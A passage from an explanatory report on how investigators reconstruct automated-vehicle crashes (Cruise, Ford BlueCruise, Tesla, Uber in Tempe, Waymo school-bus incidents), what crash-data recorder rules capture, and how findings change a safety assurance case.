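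4. It moved about 20 feet at 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the taxi also misjudged its own location and failed to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

At each step, an engineer can name a quantity and compare it with what happened: the woman's position, the type of impact, the planned response and the lane. Outsiders can follow the chain of steps but can't repeat the analysis, because Koopman (2024) worked only from a redacted version of Exponent's 86-page review.

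Cruise also chose its reviewers, including the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which examined how the company had dealt with regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said this was partly because, at a meeting the morning after the collision, the company failed to disclose that the taxi had dragged the woman. An authority therefore needs access to the recordings as well as the company's account of them.

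### Crashes that leave less to examine

In two crashes in early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free driver-assistance system, hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. NTSB (2026) found no record that the driver or the system braked or steered just before either crash. Its investigators concluded that drivers' overreliance on automation contributed to both (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Ford replied that the investigation had found no equipment failures in BlueCruise, so these crashes are the kind that ISO 21448 covers.

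According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, the driver in San Antonio got two alerts to watch the road in the last 30 seconds before the crash but took no evasive action. BlueCruise did not detect the stopped car in its lane. Brake records can confirm that nobody braked, but they can't show why the system missed the car.

Control data can settle some questions completely. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver in Texas overrode the car's automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down, which investigators can establish without explaining a neural network. Control data is less conclusive when the automation itself does something strange. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance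 engaged. The speed data can show that the cars stopped, but Tesla redacted the reasons from the crash reports.

### What recorder rules capture

The US rule on event data recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, specifies what a recorder must store but does not require manufacturers to fit one. For years the required data included speed, accelerator position and brake use over the five seconds before a crash, and a 2024 amendment extends this period to 20 seconds for future vehicles. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires cars to store when the system was switched on or off and when it signalled the driver to take over.

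| What the Tempe investigators used | US event data recorder | UN Regulation 157 storage | Uber's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and braking | Yes | Left to a separate recorder | Yes |
| Whether the automation was on | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| Classifications and predicted paths | No | No | Yes |
| Sensor data for a replay | No | No | Yes |

The last two rows contain most of the explanation of the Tempe crash, and Uber had recorded those data for its own purposes. The SUV's factory-fitted modules kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data, and recorded nothing about Volvo's emergency braking because that system was switched off. NTSB could still use them to check Uber's speed data, because Uber had not built them. In Austin, cameras on the school bus offered a similar check.

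After the BlueCruise crashes, NTSB called for requirements to record crash data and automatically notify manufacturers, since no federal rule requires partial automation systems to record data during a crash. A rule that covered only the pedals and the automation's status would have helped establish who was in control. Explaining a failure like the one in Tempe would also require a record of what the system detected and predicted. EASA's recording objectives and the Machinery Regulation's duty to log safety-related decisions come closer to requiring such a record.

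### A car driven by a single network

If Uber's SUV had run on a single network that turned camera images directly into steering and braking, the timeline's columns for classification and predicted path would have been empty. The investigators would have had the images, the commands and millions of internal activations with no agreed meaning.

If investigators had the exact network and its original input, they could still experiment by replaying the last seconds before the crash with the bicycle erased, the street brightened or a crosswalk added. If the network braked only when there was a crosswalk, they would know that the lack of one contributed to the crash. They would need a simulator to see what happened after the SUV braked, because the recorded images would no longer match its position.

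It is hard to know what to alter. Investigators found the discarded positions through Uber's log, and few people would have guessed that cause from the video. With a single network, they would have to think of each possible cause before they could test it, though a heat map might suggest some. A reasoning trace could fill the empty columns with sentences, but the investigators would have to check whether it gave the real cause.

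A replay also needs recordings that no rule for event data recorders requires. Eight cameras that each take ten two-megapixel images a second produce about 480 MB of uncompressed data per second, or 14 GB in half a minute. A vehicle can easily store that much without compression, which could alter the images enough to change the network's output.

A single network would also be harder to repair. Uber could change the rule that discarded earlier positions, but the developers of a single network would have to retrain it, perhaps with more images of people crossing away from crosswalks, and then check that it had not become worse at something else.

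### One explained failure and the rest of the fleet

An explanation of one failure can show that a whole fleet is unsafe under certain conditions. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on while the stop arms were still out. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software release changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. After this change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it move.

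All 3,067 vehicles ran the affected software, so Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. Even before this explanation, NHTSA had inferred from a single incident and the roughly two million miles Waymo's cars drove each week that similar incidents had probably happened before.

The same explanation could not show that the repaired fleet was safe. Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. Eight weeks later, the car in Austin passed the school bus after the remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, so the cause was apparently different. The repair may have worked as intended but removed only one of at least two causes of the behaviour.

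According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA has since opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents happened after the company said it had completed the repair. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation depends on someone noticing the violation and reporting it. Counts of the stopped school buses that the fleet met and the ones it passed would be better evidence. If the cars met 30,000 and passed none, all while running the same software, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that they pass fewer than one in 10,000.

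### How a finding changes the assurance case

A finding enters an assurance case as a defeater of a particular claim. The developers then have to change the system or narrow the claim, and to collect evidence that the defeater no longer applies. For example:

| Finding | Claim it defeats | Change made or possible | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe: a new classification erased the woman's earlier positions | The car predicts where detected people will go | Uber kept the positions | Replays of many scenes in which classifications change |
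| Tempe: the operator looked down for 34% of the time the SUV was moving | A person will take over in time | Uber put two people in each car and monitored the driver's attention | Measured glances and takeover times |
| Cruise: the taxi misjudged the impact and pulled over | The taxi responds safely after a collision | It could stay still unless its sensors show that nobody is underneath | Staged collisions with dummies lying close to the taxi |
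| Austin: the assistant gave a wrong answer | Remote assistants resolve the car's doubts correctly | Waymo could check the answer against the car's own detections | The assistants' error rate on test prompts |

Replaying the original accident is not enough to support any of these claims, because the developers know that scene and have repaired the software with it in mind. Testing variations, as Volvo did with 20 versions of the woman's movement, is better because it checks whether the result depends on the details of the original accident.

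Checking the second row of the table required no explanation of the software. Uber could have discovered from its own recordings that the claim about takeovers was false. The NTSB found that Uber could review how its operators behaved but rarely did so, and that it had removed the second operator from its cars some months before the crash.

Claims about changes made after an accident should also be limited to the conditions in which the changes were tested. After removing the one-second delay, which was meant to prevent braking for false alarms, Uber reported no increase in such braking. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. An assurance case could use that result for cars at 25 mph, but not at the 45 mph Uber had allowed in Tempe.
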